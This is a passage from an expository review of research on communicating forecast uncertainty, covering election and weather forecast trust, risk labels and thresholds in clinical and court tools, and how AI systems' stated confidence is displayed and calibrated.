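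Correll, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Looks Good To Me*, showed how much smoothing can hide in charts of raw data. People looked for the odd one out among 20 charts. Nineteen showed ordinary random samples, and the other showed a sample in which a fifth of the values were identical. People answered correctly 35% of the time with heavily smoothed density plots and 85% of the time with plots of faint, overlapping dots, in which the repeated value appeared as a dark spot. The dots were data points, not quantiles of a forecast, so the result supports the general worry about smoothing more than it supports quantile dotplots.

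In *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025) give similar advice to statisticians checking a model's predictions against data. They often prefer quantile dotplots to histograms and density plots because the dots preserve steps and outliers and make small probabilities at the edges easy to judge. They base this on worked examples and their own experience, not on an experiment with readers.

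They use 100 dots, although riders did no better with 100 dots than with a curve. That many dots suits a statistician looking for flaws in a model, who has time to study the chart and needs to see its detailed shape. Riders glancing at a phone only need to know how many dots come before a certain time, so 20 or 50 are enough.

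## What happens to trust when a public forecast changes or turns out wrong?

On the last day of the 2016 US presidential campaign, the website FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 71% chance of winning. Donald Trump won, and many people thought the forecast had failed. But if forecasts are well calibrated, candidates given a 71% chance should lose 29% of the time. Readers who treat 71% as a promise may ignore the next forecast, however good it is. They may also trust a forecast less if it keeps changing, even if every change reflects new evidence.

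### How much should one miss count?

Some loss of trust after a miss is reasonable, and the loss should be larger when the forecast was more confident. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a forecaster's 71% is right and that the forecast is no better than a coin toss. The favourite loses 29% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. After a loss, the reader should put the chance that the forecaster was right at 0.29/(0.29 + 0.50), or 37%. The neuroscientist Sam Wang gave Clinton a 98% chance, and for his forecast the same calculation lowers the reader's confidence from 50% to 4%.

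A longer record would make it easier to judge a forecaster's calibration, but elections are rare. In *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) consider a forecaster who gives ten independent events a 70% chance each. Anything from five to nine successes would be consistent with good calibration, and ten presidential elections take about 40 years. Counting each state separately doesn't make up for the short record, because polling errors tend to affect many states at once. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood point out that the relationship between polls and results can also change over time, which makes an old record a poorer guide to the next forecast.

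If readers punish every miss, forecasters have a reason to hedge by moving their forecasts toward 50%. According to Gelman and colleagues, events that FiveThirtyEight put at 20% happened about 14% of the time, and those it put at 80% happened about 88% of the time. These figures come from only a few election years, but they fit the site's stated preference for conservative forecasts. Hedging protects a forecaster's reputation but misleads readers who take the number at face value. Forecasters also have a reason to be bold, because bold predictions attract attention and the media often forgive the ones that fail.

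### Choosing a forecaster ten times

*In Dice We Trust* (Yang, Mortenson and colleagues, 2024) tested which displays keep people's trust over repeated elections. In three experiments, 498 people each followed ten simulated US presidential elections on a realistic website. Before each election, they saw a forecast and decided whether to vote for their candidate. Afterwards, they learned who had won, rated the forecast, and chose which website to use for the next election. Each website had a different display, so these choices served as a measure of trust.

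The text display gave each candidate's wins "in 100 outcomes" and a range of electoral votes. The dotplot showed 100 possible results, and the interval display showed each candidate's likely range of votes as a shaded bar. The fourth display was an animated board where balls bounced through rows of pegs and piled up like the dots in the dotplot. A more uncertain forecast had more rows. The table shows how often people chose each display by the last election.

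| Experiment | People | Text | Dotplot | Intervals | Ball-drop board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 44% | 37% | 18% | – |
| 2 | 119 | – | 66% | – | 34% |
| 3 | 79 | 56% | 44% | – | – |

Text was the most popular display, with dotplots close behind. But the labels on these two displays gave the chance of winning as a count, while the labels on the intervals and the ball-drop board didn't, so people may have wanted that number more than the words or dots. People also had reasons other than trust for their choices. When asked how they chose, 22% mentioned accuracy, 19% mentioned how easy the display was to understand, and 15% just said they liked it. People rated the forecasts as similarly accurate, reliable and trustworthy across displays, with ratings averaging about 5 out of 7.

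Each participant saw the favourite lose in two of ten forecasts. This was a fair test, since the win probabilities, from 5% to 94%, imply 2.5 upsets on average. The researchers also chose the forecasts so that those that favoured the loser came about as close to the final electoral vote count as those that favoured the winner. People still trusted a forecast more when the favourite won, which raised the rating of intervals by about a third of a point in the first experiment. They were also more likely to choose a display again if its forecast had favoured their own candidate, although this effect was less consistent.

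The game also provides a rough check on people's decisions. Voting cost one coin and raised the prize for a win from three coins to five, so it was worthwhile on average only if the candidate's chance of winning was above 50%. In the first experiment, when that chance was 45% and voting was a small mistake, about 65% of people with dotplots voted, compared with 50% of those with text. At 15%, where voting was a larger mistake, 9% of people with dotplots voted, compared with 16% of those with intervals. However, people had mostly chosen their own display, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and 13% of participants said they always voted.

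### Correcting a forecast for the reader's distortion

If readers treat 71% as near certainty, a designer could show them a lower number. Yang and colleagues tried this with a formula for the probability that readers act on when the true one is p:

perceived p = Φ(α + β × Φ⁻¹(p))

The function Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into the share of the area to its left, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. The number α shifts all the probabilities up or down, and a β above 1 pushes them away from 50%. The researchers set α to zero so the correction would treat both parties alike. They then estimated β from new tests with about 50 people per display and got 2.14 for text, 2.02 for dotplots and 1.55 for intervals.

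With a β of 2.14, a reader who sees 71% acts as though it were 88%. For that reader to act as though it were 71%, the display has to show 60%. The researchers multiplied the spread of the forecast by β, so the text and dotplot versions showed about twice the model's uncertainty. They disclosed the adjustment in a note on the website.

The correction raised the average rating of dotplots by 0.16 points out of 7, but had no clear effect on which websites people chose. One reason may be that it can't change who is ahead. The favourite still has more than a 50% chance, so someone who judges a forecast by its favourite will still think it was wrong if the favourite loses.

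The correction also assumes the measured distortion applies to everyone. A reader who already takes 71% to mean 71% would be misled if shown 60% instead. People choosing between gambles usually distort high probabilities in the opposite direction, so a correction based on β from one task could increase the distortion in another.

Yang and colleagues also tried marking the actual result on the forecast after each election, for example as one of the 100 dots, to show people that the result had been among the possibilities. The marking made little difference on average and sometimes lowered ratings, perhaps because it reminded people that the forecast had been wrong.

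### Two tests during real elections

Simulated elections leave out the feelings that people have about real candidates. For *Swaying the Public?*, Yang, Cai and colleagues built a working website that forecast the governor races in the 2022 US midterms. They surveyed 1,327 people in 15 states before showing them the site, then 1,020 of them as they used it and 884 after the results. They assigned each person one of four displays: a single dotplot, a pair of dotplots, a pair of intervals or a ball-drop board.

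After people saw the site, their trust in the forecaster's competence was 0.5 points higher on a seven-point scale if the site favoured a Democrat, and 0.8 points higher if it favoured a Republican. But the first survey had asked about election forecasts in general, so part of this rise may reflect the change of question. The study also had no comparison group that saw no forecast. After the election, trust rose by about another 0.8 points in states where the site had correctly favoured a Democrat.

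Nevada was the only state where the favourite lost. Trust there was 0.28 points lower than the researchers' model predicted it would have been after a correct forecast. The difference is small, and with only one such state, the study can't separate the effect of a miss from everything else about that race. It found no clear evidence that any display reduced the loss of trust.

In the field study, intervals generally had the strongest effect on trust before the election, but people chose them least often in the simulated elections. The single dotplot raised trust most after the results. The studies may disagree because people in the field study saw only one display and one result, and couldn't switch displays. The ball-drop board did poorly in both studies. Some people in 2022 thought it looked random or unscientific, although the random bouncing was meant to represent the uncertainty.

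The reasons people gave suggest that design has limited influence. In 25% of responses before the election, people said the forecast matched what they already knew or believed. In 38% of responses afterwards, they said it had matched the result.

A changing vote count can also mislead people. In 2020, Pennsylvania shifted towards Joe Biden as officials counted mail-in ballots, and some people took the shift as a sign of fraud. In *Through a Live Elections Dashboard, Darkly*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare people for such shifts during the 2024 presidential count. All versions of their website showed the votes so far and how many remained. Some also had a live forecast of how each candidate's share might change over the next week, a written explanation of why it might change, or both. The forecast drew a new possible path over shaded bands every two seconds.

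The researchers assigned 795 people to the four versions. Only 308 opened a page for a swing state (a closely contested one), and 167 answered a survey during the count. Among the survey respondents, the live forecast raised confidence in the count by 0.43 points on a six-point scale (95% interval −0.03 to 0.90) and lowered belief in evidence of fraud by 0.60 points (0.10 to 1.09). The written explanations had no clear effect on either measure. People with the simplest version were slightly more likely to take part, so dropout may have affected the comparison.

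Participants' confidence in the count depended more on their party than on the forecast. As Trump took the lead, confidence rose by about 1.0 point among Republican-leaning participants and fell by 0.5 among Democratic-leaning ones. In interviews with 16 people, several said the live forecasts were of little use. Early in the night, the bands were so wide that one person compared them to a coin toss, which was a fair reading of the forecast. Later, the forecasts agreed with what people already believed. Others gave the forecasts little weight because new votes could soon change them.

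A designer who chooses the forecast display people trust most could choose one they read badly. Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)*, showed 1,299 people forecasts of US deaths from COVID-19. People trusted a chart with a single 95% interval more than most charts with several separate forecasts, but they were most likely to predict wrongly whether deaths would rise or fall when they used the single-interval chart. Their trust also stayed high when the researchers relabelled the same band as a 50% or even a 25% interval.

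### How many digits does a win probability deserve?

Small changes in a vote forecast cause much larger changes in the chance of winning. Gelman and colleagues illustrate this with the 2020 election. Suppose Biden's expected share of the two-party vote is 54%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and he needs 51.7% to win the electoral college. His chance of winning is

Φ((54 − 51.7)/2) = 87.5%.

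If his expected share is 53.5% instead, the chance falls to 81.6%. Half a point of vote share changes the win probability by about 6 points, so a 1-point change in win probability corresponds to about a tenth of a point in the vote. Nobody can measure public opinion that precisely, and Gelman and colleagues conclude that even the last digit of a whole percentage isn't informative.

That conclusion is too strong. A forecaster who is unsure of the 54% can include that doubt in the forecast. If the 54% could be off by about half a point, the standard deviation rises from 2 to 2.06 points and the win probability falls only from 87.5% to 86.8%. The best estimate is still 87%, and rounding it doesn't show readers how far a better poll could move it.

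If stated probabilities are typically off by 6 points, rounding them to the nearest 10% raises the typical error only to about 6.7 points. The case for rounding depends on whether readers overreact to small changes, such as a fall from 87% to 86%. Gelman and colleagues object that rounding would turn 96% into 100% and would sometimes make the display jump from 90% to 80%. In 2020, FiveThirtyEight and the *Economist* both settled on whole percentages, alongside summaries that emphasised the uncertainty. At one point, the *Economist* put Biden's chance at "better than 19 in 20 or 97%".

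Win probabilities can also make forecasters seem to disagree more than they do. At one point in 2020, the *Economist* gave Biden an 87% chance of winning and FiveThirtyEight gave him 71%. Their forecasts of his vote share were much closer. The *Economist* predicted about 54%, with a standard error of 2 points, and FiveThirtyEight predicted about 53%, with a standard error of 3. Prices in prediction markets, where people bet on the result, implied only a 50% to 60% chance that year. Gelman and colleagues caution that a market price doesn't translate directly into a probability. A price and a forecast may therefore not be directly comparable.

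### Should the win probability appear at all?

The argument for leaving out the chance of winning is that people confuse it with vote share. A candidate with 60% of the vote wins by a landslide, but a 60% chance of winning means a very close race. In interviews for *The Backstory to "Swaying the Public?"* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2024), people mixed up the two. If readers think a close race is already decided, some might not bother to vote. *Projecting Confidence* (2021) makes a version of this argument, that people are more willing to vote when they think their vote could decide the result.

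Oleg Urminsky disputes that probabilistic forecasts lower turnout in a reply quoted in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020). He and Lucy Shen found that people underestimated how close races were when they saw win probabilities and overestimated it when they saw expected margins. The errors were small in close elections, where lost votes could matter most, and the researchers found no effect on voting intentions.

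The 2022 field study gives some evidence that how a race looks in a forecast affects whether people intend to vote. When the forecast favoured a Republican, people shown paired intervals rated their intention to vote 0.8 points higher than those shown a single dotplot. Two overlapping ranges may make a race look closer than one pile of dots split at 50%. But people who intend to vote don't always do so, and 77% of those who finished the study said they had voted, compared with a turnout of about 46%.

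Jessica Hullman praised the *Economist* for leading its forecast of the 2021 German election with ranges of seats, without a best guess or a chance of winning. Readers had to face the uncertainty because they had no single number to look at instead. She acknowledged that there was little evidence on removing best guesses, and that marking the average had made only a small difference in her own experiment with Kale and Kay. One commenter worried that withholding the number is paternalistic, and that another news outlet would publish it anyway, perhaps with fewer caveats. In *In Dice We Trust*, people choosing between websites preferred displays that stated the chance of winning, which makes this a practical concern.

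### When a weather forecast misses

Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust*, describe a road-salting experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc (2012). Participants trusted temperature forecasts less and took protective action less often when the forecasts had larger errors. Adding the chance of freezing to the forecasts raised trust, reduced the damage from errors and led to more cost-effective decisions.

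In *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2011) had suggested one reason to expect this, which is that a forecast may seem less wrong if the actual weather was among the stated possibilities. Burgeno and Joslyn add that people already know forecasts are uncertain, so one that states the uncertainty may seem more honest.

This looks more encouraging than the election results, but the experiments compared different things. The salting experiment compared a temperature alone with a temperature and a probability, while the election experiments compared displays that all showed uncertainty in some form. It's quite possible that adding a probability helps trust a good deal, but changing how it is displayed helps only a little.

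In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) gave people a temperature forecast and advice on whether to salt roads. According to Burgeno and Joslyn, adding a probability preserved trust better than reducing false alarms did, and made people more likely to follow the warnings.

Adding probabilities to a forecast likely helps only if they are reliable. In one experiment by Burgeno and Joslyn (2020), heavy snow came half the time whatever probability the forecast gave, and adding those probabilities had no detectable benefit.

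### When the forecast changes before the event

A good forecast should change as evidence arrives, but there is a limit to how much it should move. Suppose a forecaster who uses all the evidence gives an event a probability p. If we square every later change, including the final jump to 0 or 1, the squares should add up on average to

p(1 − p).

If a forecaster updates correctly, the squared changes in the forecast, including the final jump to 0 or 1, add up on average to the starting probability times one minus that probability. For a 71% forecast, this is about 0.21. Daily changes of 1 percentage point over a 155-day campaign give a squared total of 0.016, which leaves nearly all the movement for election night. Daily changes of 5 points would give 0.39, which is more than the average for any starting probability. One campaign can exceed the average by chance, but a forecaster who often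 exceeds it is overreacting to the news.

Readers rarely do this calculation, and meteorologists sometimes hold back updates for fear of confusing them. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration treats consistency as good practice, according to Burgeno and Joslyn. But later forecasts tend to be more accurate, so holding one back usually leaves readers with a less accurate forecast.

In Burgeno and Joslyn's 2020 experiments, participants saw snow forecasts two days and one day before a storm, then decided whether to close schools. A change of about 2 inches between the forecasts lowered trust, but an error of about the same size lowered it more. When the final forecast was wrong, an earlier change reduced trust little further. Participants also seemed to learn from the changes. They relied more on the newer forecast, expected a wider range of possible snowfall and closed schools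 more readily.

The 2023 experiment used pairs of forecasts from historical records, so the changes varied in size as real ones do. Each of the 398 students made 130 decisions about whether to close a school. They lost 2 points for closing it, and 6 points for leaving it open if at least 6 inches of snow fell. Half the students saw only the expected snowfall, and the rest also saw the chance of 6 inches or more.

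In Burgeno and Joslyn's study, larger changes to a forecast raised students' trust, especially when they also saw the probabilities. The researchers had predicted that changes would lower trust. They suggest that a change warned students about the uncertainty and made them more cautious. Errors lowered trust, but less so when students saw probabilities, which also led to better decisions.

Caution may have been especially useful in this game. At those prices, the best rule was to advise closing when the chance of 6 inches or more was above one third, but the instructions told students to advise closing if they expected that much. A student who took "expected" to mean "more likely than not" would have waited for a chance above 50% and left too many schools open, so more caution could have improved that student's decisions. In a task where people already protect themselves too readily, it could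 make decisions worse.

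## How should a model's probability be shown to the person who decides?

Hospitals, courts and chatbot companies use software to calculate probabilities, which people then use to make decisions. A hospital computer might recalculate a patient's risk of collapse every 15 minutes, while a nurse decides whether to call a doctor. A human forecaster who says "likely" may have no exact number in mind, but software calculates one before the screen shows "high risk". The designer can therefore choose whether to round the number. Whoever sets the cutoffs between labels makes part of the decision.

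### Who decides what "high risk" means?

FoVOx is a tool that estimates the chance that a psychiatric patient will commit another violent offence within two years. It labels risks below 5% as low, from 5% to 20% as medium and above 20% as high. *Assessment of violence risk in 440 psychiatric patients in China* reports scores for 101 patients, ranging from 1% to 40%. The "medium" label covered 76 of them, although one "medium" patient's risk could be four times another's.

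Such a label works badly for anyone whose threshold for acting lies inside a bin. Suppose a clinic can offer extra support that costs 1 and reliably prevents a harm that costs 10, so its threshold under the cost-loss model is 10%. Of its 100 patients labeled "medium", 60 have an exact risk of 7% and 40 have an exact risk of 15%.

| When the clinic offers support | Patients supported | Cost of support | Expected cost of harm | Total |
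|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only at "high" | 0 | 0 | 102 | 102 |
| At "medium" or "high" | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| When the exact risk is above 10% | 40 | 40 | 42 | 82 |

If the clinic acts only on "high", it misses all 40 patients it should support. If it also acts on "medium", it supports 60 more patients whose risk doesn't justify the cost. Either way, it spends about a fifth more than it would with the exact figures. Rounding percentages to the nearest 5% would solve the problem, and so would moving the edge of "high" to 10%. But the new edge would mislead another clinic whose threshold is 20%, for which the old edge worked perfectly.

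Designers often choose a cut-off without considering costs at all. One common method, the Youden index, picks the cut-off that gives the largest sum of sensitivity (the share of patients who deteriorate that the alarm catches) and specificity (the share of other patients for whom it stays silent). Suppose the model is well calibrated and a share π of all patients deteriorate. Extending the alarm to a patient with risk p raises sensitivity in proportion to p/π and lowers specificity in proportion to (1 − p)/(1 − π). The two balance when

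p = π.

The method therefore sets the threshold at the base rate. If 5% of patients deteriorate, the alarm goes off when a patient's predicted risk is above 5%, as though a missed case were 20 times as bad as a needless check. If the share of patients who deteriorate rises to 10%, the implied ratio falls to 10, even though neither mistake has become more or less harmful.

*Machine learning-based early warning system for hemodynamic deterioration in cardiovascular ICU patients* gives two cut-offs for the same model, 0.32 based on the Youden index and 0.85 designed to avoid false alarms. A patient with a score of 0.5 would set off the alarm in a hospital that uses the first cut-off but not in one that uses the second. Offering hospitals the choice makes sense, but a nurse who sees only the alarm can't tell which cut-off the hospital chose.

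A score from 0 to 100 can also look like a percentage when it isn't one. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes a system at Stanford Hospital that alerts a patient's nurse and physician when the patient's score reaches 65. The hospital chose 65 because a validation study found that it maximised precision and recall, at 20%. Precision is the share of alerts followed by deterioration, so about four in five alerts would be false. Someone who read a score of 65 as a 65% risk would overestimate the average risk among patients who trigger alerts more than threefold.

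Other displays make it hard to know what the levels measure. In *AI-Based Delirium Risk Prediction Compared With the Validated 4AT-Score Screening Tool*, a red icon marks patients in the top 5% for risk and a yellow icon marks the next 10%. The icons help staff decide whom to see first, but they don't show whether a patient's risk is 15% or 60%. The COVID-19 display in *Multisite implementation of a workflow-integrated machine learning system* had ten levels. Levels 1 to 6 were based on the probability of needing inpatient care within 72 hours, and levels 8 to 10 on the probability of needing critical care within 24 hours. When a patient moved from level 6 to level 8, the level reflected the risk of a different event. The designers reduced the confusion by also showing a separate low, moderate or high rating for each event.

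US judges who use the Public Safety Assessment when deciding whether to release someone before trial see a recommendation as well as risk scores. According to *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021), the tool adds up points for nine risk factors to produce a six-level score for missing court, another for new crimes, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. A second formula turns these into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no money up front. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) explains that this formula also includes the jurisdiction's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour, so the recommendation depends on a threshold that the judge may not share. In a randomised trial, the recommendation tended to be harsher than the judge's decision when the two differed. This doesn't show which was right, since the judges may have had higher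 thresholds or had information the tool didn't use.

Moving a cut-off can also change how useful a tool appears. In simulations from *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), the measured effect of a risk tool on the correctness of judges' decisions depended on the score at which it flagged someone. A trial therefore tests a model together with its cut-offs, so a court that changes the cut-offs can't assume its result still holds.

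### Labels and percentages in expert hands

Preferences for labels or percentages vary by field. *Improving Our Risk Communication* describes an overwhelming preference for terms such as "low" and "high" among people who assess and manage offenders, despite little agreement on what the terms mean. In *Clinician perspectives on the utility and acceptability of OxSATS*, 11 of 15 clinicians preferred percentages to labels for a suicide-risk tool. Some of the family doctors and people with depression in *The Value of Clinical Prediction Models in General Practice* thought that three broad categories were enough.

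None of this shows which format leads to better decisions. *Forks Over Knives* (2020) notes little evidence that risk categories help people make better-informed decisions, but warns that finer figures could make judges less consistent. Consistency is useful only when the cases are alike, and a 6% risk is different from a 19% risk. *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* adds that people misread numerical measures too. *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health*, which updates FoVOx, cites the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline, under which prediction models should now give individual probabilities rather than rely mainly on categories.

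Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, directly compared a category with a number. They asked 51 US oncologists to estimate how long three imaginary patients with advanced lung cancer would live, then showed them a prediction from an imaginary algorithm and asked again. The prediction took one of three forms: a label that compared the patient with the doctor's other patients ("a poor prognosis"), a range of months ("18 to 24 months"), or both. An estimate counted as accurate if it was within 33% of a published index.

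Before doctors saw the prediction, 55% of their estimates were accurate. This rose to 57% with the label, 82% with the range and 88% with both. The label alone made almost no difference, though adding it to the range may have helped slightly. But the researchers had centred each range on the index they used to score the estimates, so a doctor who copied the middle of the range was bound to be accurate. The result therefore mostly shows that doctors accepted the number.

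Before seeing the prediction, the doctors recommended a conversation about future care in 82% of cases and a referral to palliative care in 70%. They changed only about 1% of these recommendations after seeing it. They may still have considered the prediction, but guidelines recommend both steps for all patients like these, so a more accurate prognosis gave them no new reason to act. A fairer test of the display would use a decision that should depend on the prognosis, such as whether to start a treatment that takes months to work.

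A trial with such a decision also found little effect. In *Impact of the VTE-PREDICT calculator on clinicians' decision making in fictional patients*, clinicians chose how long to treat imaginary patients who had had blood clots in their veins. Those who saw each patient's calculated risks made much the same choices as those who didn't. The researchers suggest that many clinicians are used to working from general risks instead of individual ones. Most of the clinicians still found the calculator useful and thought it had contributed to their decisions.

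### When an AI system shows its confidence

A percentage beside an AI system's answer usually means the chance that the answer is right. In principle, it lets people follow the system when it is likely to be right and rely on themselves when it isn't. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, tested this with 50 people who had no training in diagnosing skin cancer. For each of 15 photographs, participants judged whether it showed cancer, saw the system's suggestion, and could then change their answer. The system was right about 12 of the 15.

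People were right 53% of the time alone and 67% of the time after seeing the system's suggestions, while the system was right 80% of the time. One group saw no confidence figure, one the system's raw percentage, one a calibrated percentage, and one the calibrated figure as counts. Only the group that saw counts was more likely to switch to the system's answer when the system's confidence was higher.

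Cao and colleagues credit the count format, but their wording also changed the numbers. For a confidence of 72%, participants read that in 100 similar samples the AI would predict 72 to be benign, and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. Someone who remembers "51 out of 100" has in effect squared the confidence. Squaring turns 72% into about 52% and 95% into about 90%, which widens the gap between them from 23 points to 38. The counts may have made people more responsive by exaggerating the differences in confidence. Showing only "72 in 100" would test the format better.

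No display made people switch to a wrong suggestion less often. The researchers call these switches over-reliance, but someone who is right half the time should usually follow a system that is right 80% of the time, and a participant who always did so would have beaten the group's average by 13 points. The scoring also treated a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. Participants at first answered "cancer" in 59% of cases, although only a fifth were cancer, and that caution could be sensible if the answer means "see a doctor".

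People also did much worse than the AI in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). They were right only 50% of the time after seeing its answers, even though they knew it had been right about 76% of the time. Explanations then made them more confident but not more accurate. People who were most confident at the start were the least likely to change their answers, and each extra point of confidence lowered the odds of a change by about 42%.

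Confidence displays affect people's impressions of chatbots only slightly. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer each, about caring for a plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some saw the chatbot's confidence as a high or low label, others as a percentage (85% or 30%), in a speech bubble or in the wording of the answer. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers 3.77 on average and that of low-confidence answers 3.62.

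People trusted the chatbot most with labels and least with percentages, though the gap was again small. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer made a clear difference. The researchers had paired high and low confidence with right and wrong answers equally often, so the displays contained no information about which answers were right. The experiment therefore can't show whether the displays help people catch mistakes.

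Part of the problem may be that people don't know what the percentage refers to. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a confidence figure as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was right or the share that came from its source. The patient misunderstood the "30–50% chance" of a side effect in the same way. Writing "85% chance that this answer is right" would probably prevent much of this confusion.

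Other studies found that the display affected trust, which is not the same as improving decisions. In *Trusting AI* (2025), 147 people chose moves in scenes from Pac-Man, Minesweeper and a soccer game, with the AI system's output shown either as a yes or no, or on a continuous scale. The continuous display increased trust for 58% of those with negative attitudes to AI. The researchers recorded whether people changed their moves, but not whether the new moves were better. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* reports that pharmacists who saw a plot of a pill-recognition system's uncertainty trusted the system more by the end, although their average trust during the task was not reliably higher.

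More detailed displays of uncertainty can discourage people from checking a model's answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of marking uncertainty in a language model's answers. Marking it word by word made people agree with the model more but didn't make them better at finding its errors. Marking uncertain relationships between facts led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the markings instead.

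Coarse displays have had some success. In *Evaluating the Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Model Reliance* (2024), people forecast college admissions with a model's help. Showing the model's uncertainty in ordered levels was more likely to bring their use of it into line with how certain it was. Displays of uncertainty can also improve decisions. In an online experiment with 445 people, those who saw a picture of a model's calibrated uncertainty decided better than those who saw only its prediction. A second experiment, with 600 people, found no meaningful difference between a needle and a dotplot.

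### Faster decisions and lower thresholds

Few of these experiments compared decision times. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that people took an average of 28.9 seconds when the AI system recommended an answer and 48.5 seconds when it helped them examine hypotheses. Brier scores were about the same in both conditions, but the recommendations led people to say yes on weaker evidence than people who had no help.

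The Brier score couldn't reveal that change. Whether the change is good depends on how much harm missed cases and unnecessary tests cause. Lower thresholds would help doctors who had been missing treatable cases, but would harm patients if doctors were already ordering too many tests.

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, found that users trusted the AI system less, agreed with it less and took longer to decide when its confidence was low. The extra time is useful if people spend it looking for mistakes, but we can't tell from decision time whether they do.

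Giving people a recommendation and the evidence together doesn't necessarily help either. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports average Brier scores of 0.173 with a recommendation alone, 0.185 with evidence alone, 0.201 with both and 0.200 with no help. The differences were not statistically significant. The model alone scored 0.178, about the same as people given its recommendation, so there is no clear sign that their own judgment added anything.

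### Does the figure deserve its digits?

An exact figure is worth showing only if the model's errors are small enough. Several companies now offer language models that answer a question with a probability instead of text. For example, a website's owner could ask whether a comment is abusive and have software delete it if the probability is above 50%. In *Typed Decision Probabilities Can Fail Silently*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 of these models on questions with exact answers.

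In one task, a bag contains 12 red tokens, 5 green, 2 blue and 1 yellow, so the chance of drawing red is 60%. The researchers asked each system yes-or-no questions ("Is the drawn token red?") and a multiple-choice question about the colour. They did the same with product ratings and with records of when customers became angry in a chat. They then applied thresholds of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A decision was wrong if the system's probability and the exact probability fell on different sides of the threshold. If the threshold for acting is 50%, an answer of 40% for red leads to the wrong decision, because the exact probability is 60%.

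The baseline was a rule that ignored the text and gave each option the same probability, such as 25% for each of four colours. This rule was wrong 13.9% of the time. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna was wrong on 0.1% of decisions with yes-or-no questions, but on 16.5% with multiple-choice questions. Three of the 13 systems were wrong more often than the rule with both kinds of question.

These errors are much larger than those from rounding. If the harm counts as a loss of 1, the three worst systems had an average regret of 0.024 to 0.071 per decision, compared with 0.016 for the rule that ignored the text. A display that rounds to the nearest 10% puts all five thresholds at the midpoint of a bin, the worst case for rounding. Even then, rounding exact, evenly spread probabilities would give an average regret of only 0.00125, so the three worst systems had roughly 20 to 60 times as much regret.

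Most of the systems that did badly still gave higher probabilities to likelier events, but on the wrong scale. The researchers corrected this by dividing the log-odds by a constant, which they chose using half of the bags. After the correction, 12 of the 13 systems beat the simple rule on the other half with at least one kind of question. The same kind of correction helped all 13 systems match human judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, but it needed examples with known answers from that task.

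One check may not be enough, even if a system keeps the same name. Zhou and colleagues asked nine of the systems the same questions again about 11 days later, and one of them, d1-ultra, changed 6.5% of its decisions. For the bags, yes-or-no questions gave more accurate results in the first run, but multiple-choice questions did in a later one. A user could not tell from a displayed "84%" whether it was accurate.

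The tasks were short texts with simple arithmetic, so the error rates may not apply to medical or legal decisions. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether someone with other evidence would notice the mistakes.

Language models that state their confidence in ordinary answers have similar problems. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. When they had to guess someone's age at death to within a year, their average confidence was 34% and their chance of being right was 10%. When they had to guess it to within 20 years, the figures were 81% and 92%. Subtracting the average gap of 9 points from every stated confidence would therefore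 make the models even more underconfident on easy questions.

The models also rounded their own figures. Those that don't reason at length before answering gave multiples of 5% in 91% of cases, compared with 61% for reasoning models. But poor calibration is a bigger problem than rounding. Rounding to the nearest 5% adds only about 0.0002 to the Brier score, while an average gap of 9 points between confidence and accuracy adds at least 0.0081, about 40 times as much.

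Newer models vary in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. According to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 98%, but its accuracy was about 82%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated under clean conditions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Small models can be much more overconfident. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters whose stated confidence was nearly full more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers were right.

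GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. Replacing each "98%" with "82%" would improve the calibration, but people still couldn't tell which answers to check. To tell, they need confidence that is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that an assistant with such confidence can be more useful than a more accurate one without it. Suppose a person is right half the time. An assistant that is right 66% of the time, with uninformative confidence, can raise that to 66%. An assistant that is right only 55% of the time, but whose confidence always shows which answers are right, can raise it to 77.5%, because the person can answer the remaining 45% of questions alone and get half of them right.

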